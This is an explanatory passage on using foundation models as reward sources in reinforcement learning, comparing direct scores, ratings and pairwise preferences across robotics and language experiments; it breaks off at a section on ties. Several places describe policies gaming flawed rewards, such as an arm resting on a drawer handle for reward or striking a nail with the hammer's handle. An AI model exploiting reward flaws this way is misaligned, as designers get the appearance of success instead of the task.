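# Foundation models as scorers and as comparers in reinforcement learning

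## How a foundation model comes to supply the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that grades the result, and changes so that its later actions earn higher rewards. For a long time, people wrote a formula to calculate the reward. In the last few years, researchers have also used foundation models. These are large models pretrained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots, or vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text. A foundation model can score one piece of behaviour or pick the better of two. Experiments comparing the two methods have had conflicting results about which one trains better systems.

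### The drawer task

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) presents 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. In one of them, the arm has to pull open a drawer. At each time step, the program that controls the arm receives a *state*, a list of 39 numbers that includes the gripper's position, how far its fingers are open, the drawer handle's position, the same readings from the previous step, and the handle's target position. The program then outputs an *action* of four numbers, three to move the gripper through space and one to set the force of its fingers. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. Here it is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

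After each action comes a reward. The policy should maximise the *return*, which adds up the rewards of the whole attempt and counts later ones a little less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the value used in Yu and colleagues' experiments, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value. So a robot arm can learn to reach for the handle, which earns no reward by itself, because doing so leads to a later reward.

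The simplest reward for this task would be 1 if the drawer is open and 0 if it isn't. The trouble is that an untrained arm moves more or less at random. It may go through a very large number of attempts without once opening the drawer, and a long run of zeros gives it nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add hints along the way. The formula that Yu and colleagues wrote for the drawer has this shape:

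$$r = 5\,\big(L(\text{handle to target}) + L(\text{gripper to handle})\big)$$

L is a function of distance that equals 1 within a set tolerance and fades toward 0 beyond it. The tolerance is 0.02 for the first distance and 0.01 for the second, and in the second distance two of the three directions count triple. Somebody had to choose these numbers, because none of them follows from the words "open the drawer". The formula also has a weakness. An arm that rests its gripper on the handle and never pulls fully satisfies the second term, so it collects at least half of the maximum reward at every step.

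Specialists also make mistakes when they write reward formulas. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) recount in *Meta-World+* that the designers of the benchmark's first version wrote one main formula, for picking up an object and placing it somewhere, and cut it down to fit the other tasks. For some tasks, optimising the result never produced a policy with a high success rate. The designers then wrote 50 mostly new formulas and checked them by training policies for 20 million steps each. Success reached roughly 90% on at least 45 of the tasks, so up to five still fell short.

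A drawer is an easy case because a formula can refer to its position. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to begin writing the reward as a function of the robot's sensors. A rough formula is always possible, but the robot will often learn to maximise it without doing what the designer wanted.

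### Two questions for the model

A foundation model lets the designer state the goal in ordinary language. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gave a vision-language model (VLM) the phrase "to open the drawer" and a picture of the scene, with the arm made transparent to focus the VLM on the drawer. The policy did not receive the picture, and its input was 39 numbers that were not given to the VLM.

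A designer can ask the VLM how good something is. In Wang and colleagues' version, the prompt contains one image, the goal, and a request for a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the goal is achieved. A second prompt then extracts the number from the VLM's written answer. The result is a *direct score*, a number given to one item judged alone. The designer can also restrict the answer to a few named levels, such as bad, average and good, which makes it a *rating*.

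The other question is which of two images is better. In response to the first prompt, the model describes each image and then any difference between them in terms of the goal. A second prompt is used to reduce that response to 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the response is inconclusive or describes no difference. Wang and colleagues discarded the −1 answers. The remaining answers are *preference labels*.

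Both questions also apply to text, where the policy is a language model, its actions are the words it writes, and the judge evaluates its responses to a prompt. A judge is *pointwise* if it evaluates one response at a time and *pairwise* if it evaluates two together.

In a third use of foundation models, a language model writes the reward formula as code, but this use appears later only as a baseline.

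### The question is separate from the final signal

Whether a policy is trained on scores or on comparisons, it usually receives numbers. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for each step or each response, and "image B beats image A" is not a reward for either image. Most comparison methods therefore train a second network, the *reward model*, on the preference labels. It learns to give each item a number, with higher numbers for preferred items. *IRPM* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that relates the probability of a preference to the difference between two hidden scores, as the common way to do this.

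The drawer experiment shows how similar the two methods can be. Wang and colleagues fitted a reward model in both cases, with the same architecture and the same number of queries to the VLM. The reward model learned to reproduce the VLM's scores in one case and to predict its choices between images in the other. Either way, the policy received a number for every image, without access to whether the VLM had been asked for a score or a comparison.

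The extra network also reduces how often the VLM has to be queried. In the drawer task, Wang and colleagues sent the VLM 40 queries for every 4,000 simulation steps, and the reward model supplied the rest of the feedback using almost no compute.

Separate scores can also be turned into a comparative reward. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, includes a test in which a model scores each image in a group on its own. The program then compares the scores pair by pair and rewards each image by the share of pairs it wins. The model was asked how good each image was, but the policy received a win rate, which keeps the order of the images and discards the size of the gaps between them. If an experiment changes both the question and the signal, we can't tell which change made the difference.

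Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction in their survey, *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They treat the feedback, which may be a score or a preference label, and the algorithm that uses it as separate components of training. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared several of the routes below under the same setup.

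| Route | What the foundation model does | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | Turns the image and the goal sentence into two lists of numbers (embeddings) | The similarity of the two lists |
| Generated number | Answers "how good is this?" with a number | That number, or a reward model's prediction of it |
| Rating | Picks one of a few named levels | A number from a reward model fitted to the ratings |
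| Comparisons with a reward model | Picks the better of two items | A number from a reward model fitted to the preference labels |
| Wins used directly | Picks the better item in many pairs | The share of its comparisons that an item wins |

The first route scores an image by how similar its embedding is to that of a sentence, without asking the model a question. A model such as CLIP has learned from captioned pictures to give matching images and sentences similar embeddings, so a picture of an open drawer should score highly against the sentence "The drawer is opened." The model still scores each image on its own. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes a test of the rating route on the same drawer task.

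A few methods use no reward model. *SP3O* (2026) learns a policy directly from preferences between short segments of behaviour. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, lists work from 2012 and 2013 that also learned policies directly from preferences, alongside other work that learned a reward function first.

### From human judges to AI judges

The practice of asking for comparisons comes from research with human judges. Christiano and colleagues were not the first to try it, but they made it work with deep neural networks on far more complex tasks than before. Their judges watched two video clips of one to two seconds each and said which they preferred. They could also rate the clips equally good or say they could not compare them, and pairs they could not compare were dropped from the data. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The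 agent learned most of the tasks, which included Atari games and simulated robotics, with between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the judges saw less than 1% of what it did.

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because they found that people could give comparisons more easily in some domains, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

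Human judges cost money, and many comparisons are needed because each one carries little information. Language models offered a cheap substitute. Gao and colleagues describe how the RLAIF project took texts that people had already compared and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, supply the preferences instead. UltraFeedback did something similar with GPT-4. Open-Hermes-Preferences holds about a million preferences from an automatic judge, while one well-known human collection has 170,000 conversations. In robot control and games, language models at first compared written descriptions of the situation. Wang and colleagues moved to images, partly because the exact state of a half-folded cloth is hard to describe in words.

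Researchers originally asked people to compare two clips because people find that easier than scoring one. The format stayed when language models replaced people as judges, but the reason for it may not apply to models. A language model doesn't get tired or forget the scale it used an hour ago, at least not in the way a person does, and it may have weaknesses that people lack. Finding out whether comparison also works better for models requires looking at the errors they make.

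### Noise and bias

Those errors come in two kinds. *Noise* is error that varies from one judgement to the next. For example, a VLM might score the same half-open drawer 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 on five tries. The average of 0.5 is right, but each single answer is unreliable. If the VLM is set to always give the same answer to the same input, the noise appears as different scores for images that a person could barely tell apart. *Bias* is error in a consistent direction. A VLM that adds 0.2 whenever the scene is brightly lit is biased, and so is one that tends to choose whichever image comes first.

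Comparisons can also be noisy. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

The distinction between noise and bias matters because a reward model learns from thousands of judgements, and random errors partly cancel across them. More data therefore reduces the effect of noise, but not of bias. The reward model learns systematic errors as if they were part of the goal, and the policy may well find them because it is trained to earn a high reward.

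### GRPO

What a given error does also depends on the learning algorithm. Many of the language-model experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the policy can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that network. It samples several responses to the same prompt, obtains a reward for each, and uses the group's average as the yardstick:

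$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Four responses with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get $A_i$ values of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

If a judge is too generous by 0.3 to every response in the group, the average also rises by 0.3 and the bias cancels out. A bias that favours some responses over others in the same group, such as a preference for long ones, remains. Because GRPO also divides by the spread, rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give exactly the same four results as before. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, a tiny amount of noise in the scores can therefore determine which of them training reinforces at full strength.

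GRPO thus turns even a direct score into a relative judgement. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. Win rates can also replace the reward model's scores. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline in which a judge compares every pair of responses to a query, and each response's win rate serves as its reward. This takes more judgements than scoring each response. A group of 8 responses needs 8 scores or 28 comparisons, and a group of 64, the size in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, needs 64 scores or 2,016 comparisons.

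## Asking the model for a score

Scores are easier to collect than comparisons. There are several ways to get a score from a foundation model, and each fails differently.

### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

CLIP's embeddings of pictures and sentences have the same length, so a formula can compare them directly. If $s$ is the embedding of the picture and $g$ that of the goal sentence, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

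$$r = \frac{g \cdot s}{\|g\|\,\|s\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Using it as the score avoids training a reward model or extracting a number from a written answer.

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues used this reward to train a simulated humanoid from single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid learned five of eight poses with 100% success: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and its success rate was 0% for both standing on one leg and crossing its arms. One member of the team watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose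 for at least half of the time steps. The team trained with four random seeds and kept the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward, so a typical run may do worse.

Some of the failures may have little to do with CLIP. The humanoid's round feet may make it impossible for it to stand on one leg. But a robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not tell the two apart.

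The reward also depended on how the simulation looked. With the simulator's original colours, kneeling succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised that to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. The size of CLIP mattered even more. The three smaller versions gave a 0% success rate on kneeling and the largest gave 100%, yet the match between CLIP's reward and human labels improved smoothly with size. Apparently, a reward can get steadily better before the policy learns the task.

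Much of what an embedding records about a picture, such as the background, is irrelevant to kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove it with a second, neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot". They drew a line through the embeddings of the two sentences, moved the picture's embedding some of the way toward that line, and then measured how far it was from the goal:

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,\alpha\, p + (1-\alpha)\, s - g\,\big\|^2$$

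Here $s$ and $g$ have length 1, and $p$ is the point on the line nearest to $s$. With α at 0, the formula gives the plain cosine. With α at 1, only the position along the line counts, which risks discarding something relevant. Values in between mostly worked better than either extreme. The eight poses above used no correction. In a separate test on kneeling, the correction brought the reward closer to human labels, most of all for the smaller CLIP models. But kneeling with the largest model already succeeded every time, so the test could not show an improvement in the policy.

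Robot arm tasks need finer distinctions than poses do. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) plotted the cosine reward over a recording of an expert opening a door. The reward should have risen as the door opened, but it was noisy and followed the progress only loosely, even though every step in the recording was sensible.

### A number in the model's answer

A VLM that writes text can work from much fuller instructions than a single sentence. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, had VLMs watch a video of a robot's whole attempt and grade the final state from 1 to 5:

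1. Nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. There is a small but insufficient change.
3. There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
4. Only one minor requirement is missing.
5. The final state meets every requirement.

Since the levels have names, this is strictly speaking a rating. It is a useful test of the direct route because the number went to the policy with no reward model in between.

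The test used a real robot arm and two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. The starting policy rarely succeeded at either. Lee and colleagues trained it for 6,000 steps with each of three sources of reward: a person who gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, their own RoboReward 8B, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about robots.

| Judge | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
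|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so 80% and 90% differ by two successes. The difference between the two VLMs on the monkey task, 10 successes against 2, is harder to attribute to chance.

An attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so 6,000 steps means at least 86 attempts. If most of them ran to the limit, the policy learned from about a hundred scores, so random errors had little chance to cancel out. Some of the errors were large. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slumped beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but 2 to one that opened the drawer. It also gave 5 to an attempt in which the monkey was still hanging above the towel.

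When Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe the first of these videos, it listed the objects correctly but then reported that the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box. It seems to have filled in what usually happens in such videos. This kind of error is worrying in a reward because a policy can earn full reward by moving in roughly the usual way without completing the task.

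The alternative is to put a reward model between the VLM and the policy, as in the drawer experiment in simulation. The reward model learns by regression: training adjusts it so that its predictions come close to the VLM's scores, for instance by minimising the average squared difference

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat r(x_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the VLM's score for image $x_i$ and $\hat r(x_i)$ is the prediction. If nearly identical pictures of a half-open drawer get scores anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a policy that receives those scores directly earns more than twice as much for some of them as for others, for no good reason. A reward model that treats the pictures alike does best by predicting their average score for all of them.

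This leaves any bias in place. The reward model can also smooth away important differences, such as whether a gripper is touching the handle or holding it.

### Ratings on a few levels

A VLM may be unable to tell a 0.6 from a 0.7 consistently, so restricting it to a few named levels may not lose any real precision. Luu, Lee and colleagues use such levels in ERL-VLM, the method they present in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. Their VLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, first analyses a picture or a short segment of behaviour and then rates it, for example as bad, average or good.

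The reward model still has to output a number, so the method needs a formula that connects numbers to levels. The reward model gives each step of a segment a reward, and the program adds these up and rescales the totals so that the lowest in the training batch is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result $\tilde R$. Boundaries $\bar R_0 = 0 \le \bar R_1 \le \dots \le \bar R_n = 1$ divide the range from 0 to 1 into $n$ levels. The probability that a segment belongs to level $i$ is then

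$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-(\tilde R - \bar R_i)(\tilde R - \bar R_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-(\tilde R - \bar R_j)(\tilde R - \bar R_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when $\tilde R$ lies between the level's two boundaries. The minus sign in front then makes the exponent positive, so that level gets the highest probability. With three levels and boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3, a segment with $\tilde R = 0.9$ has a 24% chance of being bad, 35% of being average and 41% of being good. These probabilities are rather even for a segment near the top of the range, because the formula as printed has no factor to sharpen them.

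In each batch, the program automatically sets the boundaries so that the reward model assigns as many segments to each level as the VLM did. If the VLM rated 60 of 100 segments bad, the program places the boundary roughly where the 60 lowest totals end.

That works badly at the start of training, when nearly all the ratings are "bad". This imbalance comes from the sampling rather than from VLM errors. The program draws segments at random from what the arm has done so far, and an untrained arm rarely moves the drawer, so many batches contain only bad segments. In such a batch, the whole range from 0 to 1 is assigned to "bad", so the batch has no information about what a better segment looks like. The reward model drifts toward predicting "bad" for everything, which leaves the policy without a useful reward signal. Comparisons suffer less from this because one of two bad segments can still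 be better than the other.

Luu and colleagues made two repairs. The first is balanced sampling. Every batch must contain segments from all the levels, and the loss gives more weight to the rare levels.

The second repair deals with wrong ratings. The original method used cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the VLM's rating. Luu and colleagues replaced it with the absolute error

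$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \big|\,\mu(i) - P(i)\,\big|$$

where $\mu(i)$ is 1 for the level that the VLM chose and 0 for the others. Take the segment with $\tilde R = 0.9$ again and suppose that it really is good. Cross-entropy pushes up the probability of the VLM's rating with a force of 1 divided by that probability. A mistaken "bad", at 24%, therefore pulls about 1.7 times as hard as a correct "good", at 41%. Under absolute error, both pull equally hard. The drawback is that a correct but surprising rating, such as the first "good" after thousands of "bad" ones, gets no extra pull either. The balanced sampling makes up for some of that.

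When Luu and colleagues removed the repairs one at a time on three Meta-World tasks, the absolute error mattered most. Balanced sampling helped most with opening the drawer and sweeping a puck into a hole. Label smoothing, a common remedy that treats every label as slightly uncertain, did not help on the drawer task. It assumes a fixed rate of random mistakes, and the VLM's rate was unknown.

Four rating levels produced a worse reward than two or three on both tasks where Luu and colleagues varied the number. Two levels worked best for the puck, which is either in the hole or not, and three for the drawer, which can be partly open. They suspect that the VLM's ratings become less consistent with more levels. With three runs per setting, the exact ranking may not replicate, but the results fit the idea that finer scales mostly add noise.

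ERL-VLM also did better than comparisons on most of the tasks Luu and colleagues tried. After training from 50 recorded demonstrations, a real robot arm opened a drawer in 60% of attempts with ERL-VLM, 37% with a sparse reward and 23% with plain imitation.

### Averaging over the possible answers

Before a language model writes its score, it computes a probability for every possible next word, including each number on the scale. The usual practice is to take the most likely number and throw the rest away. Suppose a judge puts a probability of 0.5 on 3, 0.3 on 4 and 0.2 on 5. The single most likely answer is 3. The average is

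$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 5 = 3.7$$

Reporting only the 3 leaves out that the judge put no probability on scores below 3 and a good deal on scores above it. A second response might get probabilities of 0.5 on 3, 0.3 on 2 and 0.2 on 1. Its most likely score is also 3, but its average is 2.3, which is 1.4 points below the first response's average.

Drawing one answer at random would be even worse. For the first response, a random draw typically misses the average by about 0.8. Someone could average many draws, but reading the probabilities gives the same result in a single query, if the model's supplier makes them available.

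*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this with four language models as judges on responses that people had already compared. In 92 of 120 cases, some of which used pairwise judging, the average agreed with the human choice more often than the most likely answer did. When GPT-4o scored one response at a time from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation, using the average raised accuracy on the RewardBench collection from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Part of the gain came from breaking ties.

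Asking the judge to reason first undid much of this gain for the smaller model. When Llama wrote an explanation before its score, accuracy with the average reached only 72.7%. The explanation commits the judge to one line of thought, so it then gives nearly all the probability to one score. For GPT-4o, the spread of the scores shrank by more than half, though accuracy with the average barely changed. Many of the robot experiments have the VLM analyse the picture before scoring it. If reasoning first also narrows the spread for pictures, those experiments have little left to average over.

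Averaging made the judge more accurate in these tests, but it can't correct bias. Nobody trained a policy in them, so they don't show whether a more accurate judge also gives a better reward.

### How far off the scores are

To test how well VLMs grade robots, Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 videos from 14 kinds of robot, each with a task description and a correct level from 1 to 5. Most public robot videos show successes, so they created failures by changing a video's instruction or cutting a successful video short. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has made some progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on "clean the pot on the stove". They also added 1,000 successful and failed attempts from RoboArena, where people had scored the robots' progress. A human annotator checked every label in the final set.

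The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the VLM's level and the correct one. The overall figure is the average across groups of videos from different sources, so RoboArena counts as one group despite its size.

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
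| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The first and last rows are the best and worst of the 22 models tested. As a rough comparison, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if all five levels were equally common. Most of these models beat that, but not by a huge margin. Their average errors also conceal large differences between groups of videos. GPT-5 was off by 0.283 on one group and by 1.366 on another.

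RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B further trained on about 45,000 scored attempts, which cut its error by a quarter. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller 4B version without the invented failures, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

GPT-5 mini's second place is somewhat suspect, because the same model had planned the altered instructions and checked the labels, and the human annotators saw its reasoning while deciding whether to accept a label. On RoboArena, where the scores originally came from people, it fell behind Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model with no special training for the task. This is what one would expect if the labels favoured GPT-5 mini, though it doesn't prove that they did.

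The mean absolute error also mixes noise with bias. Suppose one judge grades every attempt exactly one level too high, and another grades each attempt one level too high or too low at random. Away from the ends of the scale, both have an error of 1. The first still puts every attempt in the right order, and an algorithm like GRPO would cancel its bias completely. The second often confuses neighbouring levels. In practice, the error still gives some indication of how well a reward model will train a policy. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with versions of a reward model that differed in accuracy, and accuracy correlated with the policies' performance at 0.83. But these versions were mostly checkpoints of one model at different stages of training, and their biases may have differed less than those of models from different companies.

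Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, came closer to separating the two kinds of error. They reworded the instructions for 2,390 cases from the same benchmark, about nine ways per case, without changing the meaning. They then counted how often a model gave the same video a failing level (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing level (4 or 5) under another. When the rewording turned an action into a description of the end state, or the reverse, this happened in 61% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% for GPT-5.1, 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11% for RoboReward 8B. Using nine wordings creates more chances for a contradiction, so these figures are higher than the rate for a single rewording, which was about 10% for GPT-5.1.

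Jeung and colleagues also averaged each model's scores over all the wordings before comparing them with the correct level, which removes some of the noise and leaves mostly consistent error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the steadiest general models, but its averaged scores were still almost a full level off. Gemini 3 Flash gave inconsistent scores about twice as often under the same kind of rewording, but its average error was smaller, at about 0.8 levels. RoboReward 8B had the smallest error, at 0.45 or less, though it had been trained on data made in the same way. A designer normally uses one instruction throughout training, so the error from its wording doesn't average out and becomes a bias in that run.

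In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-5 mini's scores against its own comparisons. They had the model score robot videos and answers to questions about them, and also compare these items in pairs. In about 20% of the pairs, the item with the lower score won the comparison. They then changed the scores as little as possible to fit the comparisons. For example, if the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the middle two scores are in the wrong order, so both are replaced by their average of 2.5, which rounds to 3.

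On a benchmark built by Wang, Zhan and colleagues, a 4B model trained on the corrected data came within 0.2 percentage points of GPT-5 mini and about ten points ahead of RoboReward 4B. The benchmark includes comparisons, which RoboReward 4B had never trained on, so the lead is weak evidence of better scoring. When a score and a comparison contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. The researchers trusted the comparisons because, in their tests, comparisons agreed better with human experts.

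## Turning comparisons into a reward

Most comparison methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model to get from preference labels to rewards.

### From choices to scores

If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the hidden scores of images A and B, the probability that the judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Nobody observes the scores themselves. The VLM reports only its choices, and training looks for scores that make those choices likely. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is

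$$-\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.2. The formula gives A a 0.69 probability of winning. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the VLM chose A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if it chose B.

The update moves the two scores in opposite directions, by an amount proportional to how unexpected the label was. With a step size of 0.1, a label for A changes the scores to 1.031 and 0.169, and a label for B changes them to 0.931 and 0.269. The label for B moves them about 2.2 times as far because it was less expected. In practice a neural network produces the scores, so the update changes the network's weights, which also moves the scores of similar-looking images. A few thousand labels can therefore produce a score for every image.

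The difference between two images' rewards depends on how often the labels disagree. If the VLM picks images like A over images like B 69% of the time, the upward and downward pushes balance at a difference of 0.8. If it always picks A, there is no downward push and the difference keeps growing. In RL-VLM-F, Wang and colleagues limit this growth by keeping each image's reward between −1 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 2 and the predicted probability can't exceed 88%. Frequent disagreement gives two images similar rewards, whether one is only slightly better than the other or much better in a way the VLM often fails to detect.

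### The loop in RL-VLM-F

Wang and colleagues train the reward model and the policy side by side. For the drawer task, the loop runs like this:

1. The arm acts for 4,000 steps. The program stores each step in a replay buffer, together with its predicted reward, and saves the picture separately.
2. The program draws 40 random pairs from the saved pictures.
3. The VLM analyses each pair and then gives it a label.
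4. The program adds the new labels to the old ones and trains the reward model on the collection.
5. The new reward model recalculates the reward of every step in the replay buffer.
6. The policy continues to train on the stored steps while the arm collects more.

The fifth step, recalculating the rewards, is necessary because the policy learns from the same stored experience many times. The original rewards came from earlier versions of the reward model, the first of which had random weights. Without the recalculation, the policy would learn from a mixture of outdated rewards.

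Step 3 uses one prompt for the analysis and another for the label. The second prompt contains no images, so a language model without vision could answer it. When Wang and colleagues merged the two prompts into one, success fell on three of four tasks.

Only the description of the goal changes from task to task. For sweeping a cube into a hole, it is "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", which is nearly a reward formula. The designers also started the gripper close to the object. This probably helps because the VLM can only compare what the policy has already done, and if the arm never touches the drawer, neither option in a pair is better than the other.

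### Motif, an earlier version in text

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), a predecessor of RL-VLM-F, used comparisons of text to train an agent to play NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. The game displays a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, for instance when the player kills a monster or bumps into a wall. Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, compared these messages two at a time. It summarised its knowledge of NetHack, analysed the two messages and then chose the first, the second or neither.

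The messages came from about 10,000 games, which Klissarov and colleagues recorded while another agent was learning to play. A reward model learned from the labels to give each message a score $r$. The program then adjusted the score before the new agent received it:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} r / N^{\beta} & \text{if } r \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold ε removes low scores, where errors in the labels could easily mislead the agent. $N$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game, and β sets how quickly the reward shrinks as the message repeats. With β at 1, a message with a count of four earns a quarter of its score. Without this reduction, the agent might find one well-rewarded event and repeat it for the rest of the game.

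An agent trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than one trained directly on the game score. Llama 2 was not given the screen or the list of possible actions, so it contributed only judgments about which events are good for a player.

### Images, segments and videos

A single picture can show how far a drawer is open, but not whether it is opening or closing. A comparison can therefore use a *segment*, a short run of consecutive steps. The Bradley-Terry formula then takes the sum of the rewards in each segment:

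$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{\sum_t r(s_t^1)}}{e^{\sum_t r(s_t^0)} + e^{\sum_t r(s_t^1)}}$$

Here $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ are the two segments and $s_t$ is the state or picture at step $t$.

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) used 20-step segments for its Meta-World tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google VLM, received three frames from each segment, along with pictures of the start and of the completed task. *CoRe* checked Gemini's labels against actual progress on ten simulated tasks.

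| What the VLM compared | Correct | Incorrect | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |
| Videos | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |

Most of the gain came from the VLM making a choice more often. When it did choose, it was right 77% of the time with videos and 73% with images. Ni and colleagues credit their prompt, which has the VLM compare the videos frame by frame, so the more detailed questions may account for part of the difference.

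Videos make it harder to work out which steps deserve the reward. If a puck reaches the hole in the last 5 of 20 steps, one label for the whole segment doesn't show that. Ni and colleagues therefore had the VLM also estimate the progress in each of three frames, from 0 to 1. The program stretches these estimates over the 20 steps and turns them into shares that add up to 1. It adds a penalty to the loss when the reward model distributes its rewards differently. The estimates are direct scores that supplement the comparisons. On seven Meta-World tasks, adding them raised the average success rate of policies trained on the learned reward from 42% to 59%.

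The full CoRe method reached 99%, but this is weak evidence of how well comparisons work alone, because CoRe adds a second reward that a language model writes as code, and that code averaged 83% on its own. Comparisons also help select the code. In each round the language model writes four candidate formulas, and the program keeps the one that most often gives the preferred segment the higher total. This test doesn't require training a policy on each formula. Choosing formulas by how often a trained policy succeeds is slower and can also go wrong. In a task where the arm should hammer in a nail, a formula chosen that way led the arm to strike the nail with the hammer's handle.

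By summing the rewards in each segment, the formula assumes that the judge favours the segment with the higher total. But CoRe's prompt tells the VLM to prefer the video whose last frame is closer to completion. If one segment has progress of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and another stays at 0.5 for all three frames, a VLM that follows the prompt chooses the first. If the rewards equalled the progress, however, the totals would be 1.0 and 1.5, and the formula would favour the second. Training on this label therefore pulls the reward away from the true progress.

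People don't seem to judge by sums either. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so its sum of rewards is lower, yet most viewers would presumably prefer it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. This model predicted the human choices they collected better than the sum did. None of these studies tested whether it also fits VLMs.

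### What to do with ties

RL-VLM-F and CoRe discard a pair when the VLM has no preference. Motif keeps it and counts half a win for each side:

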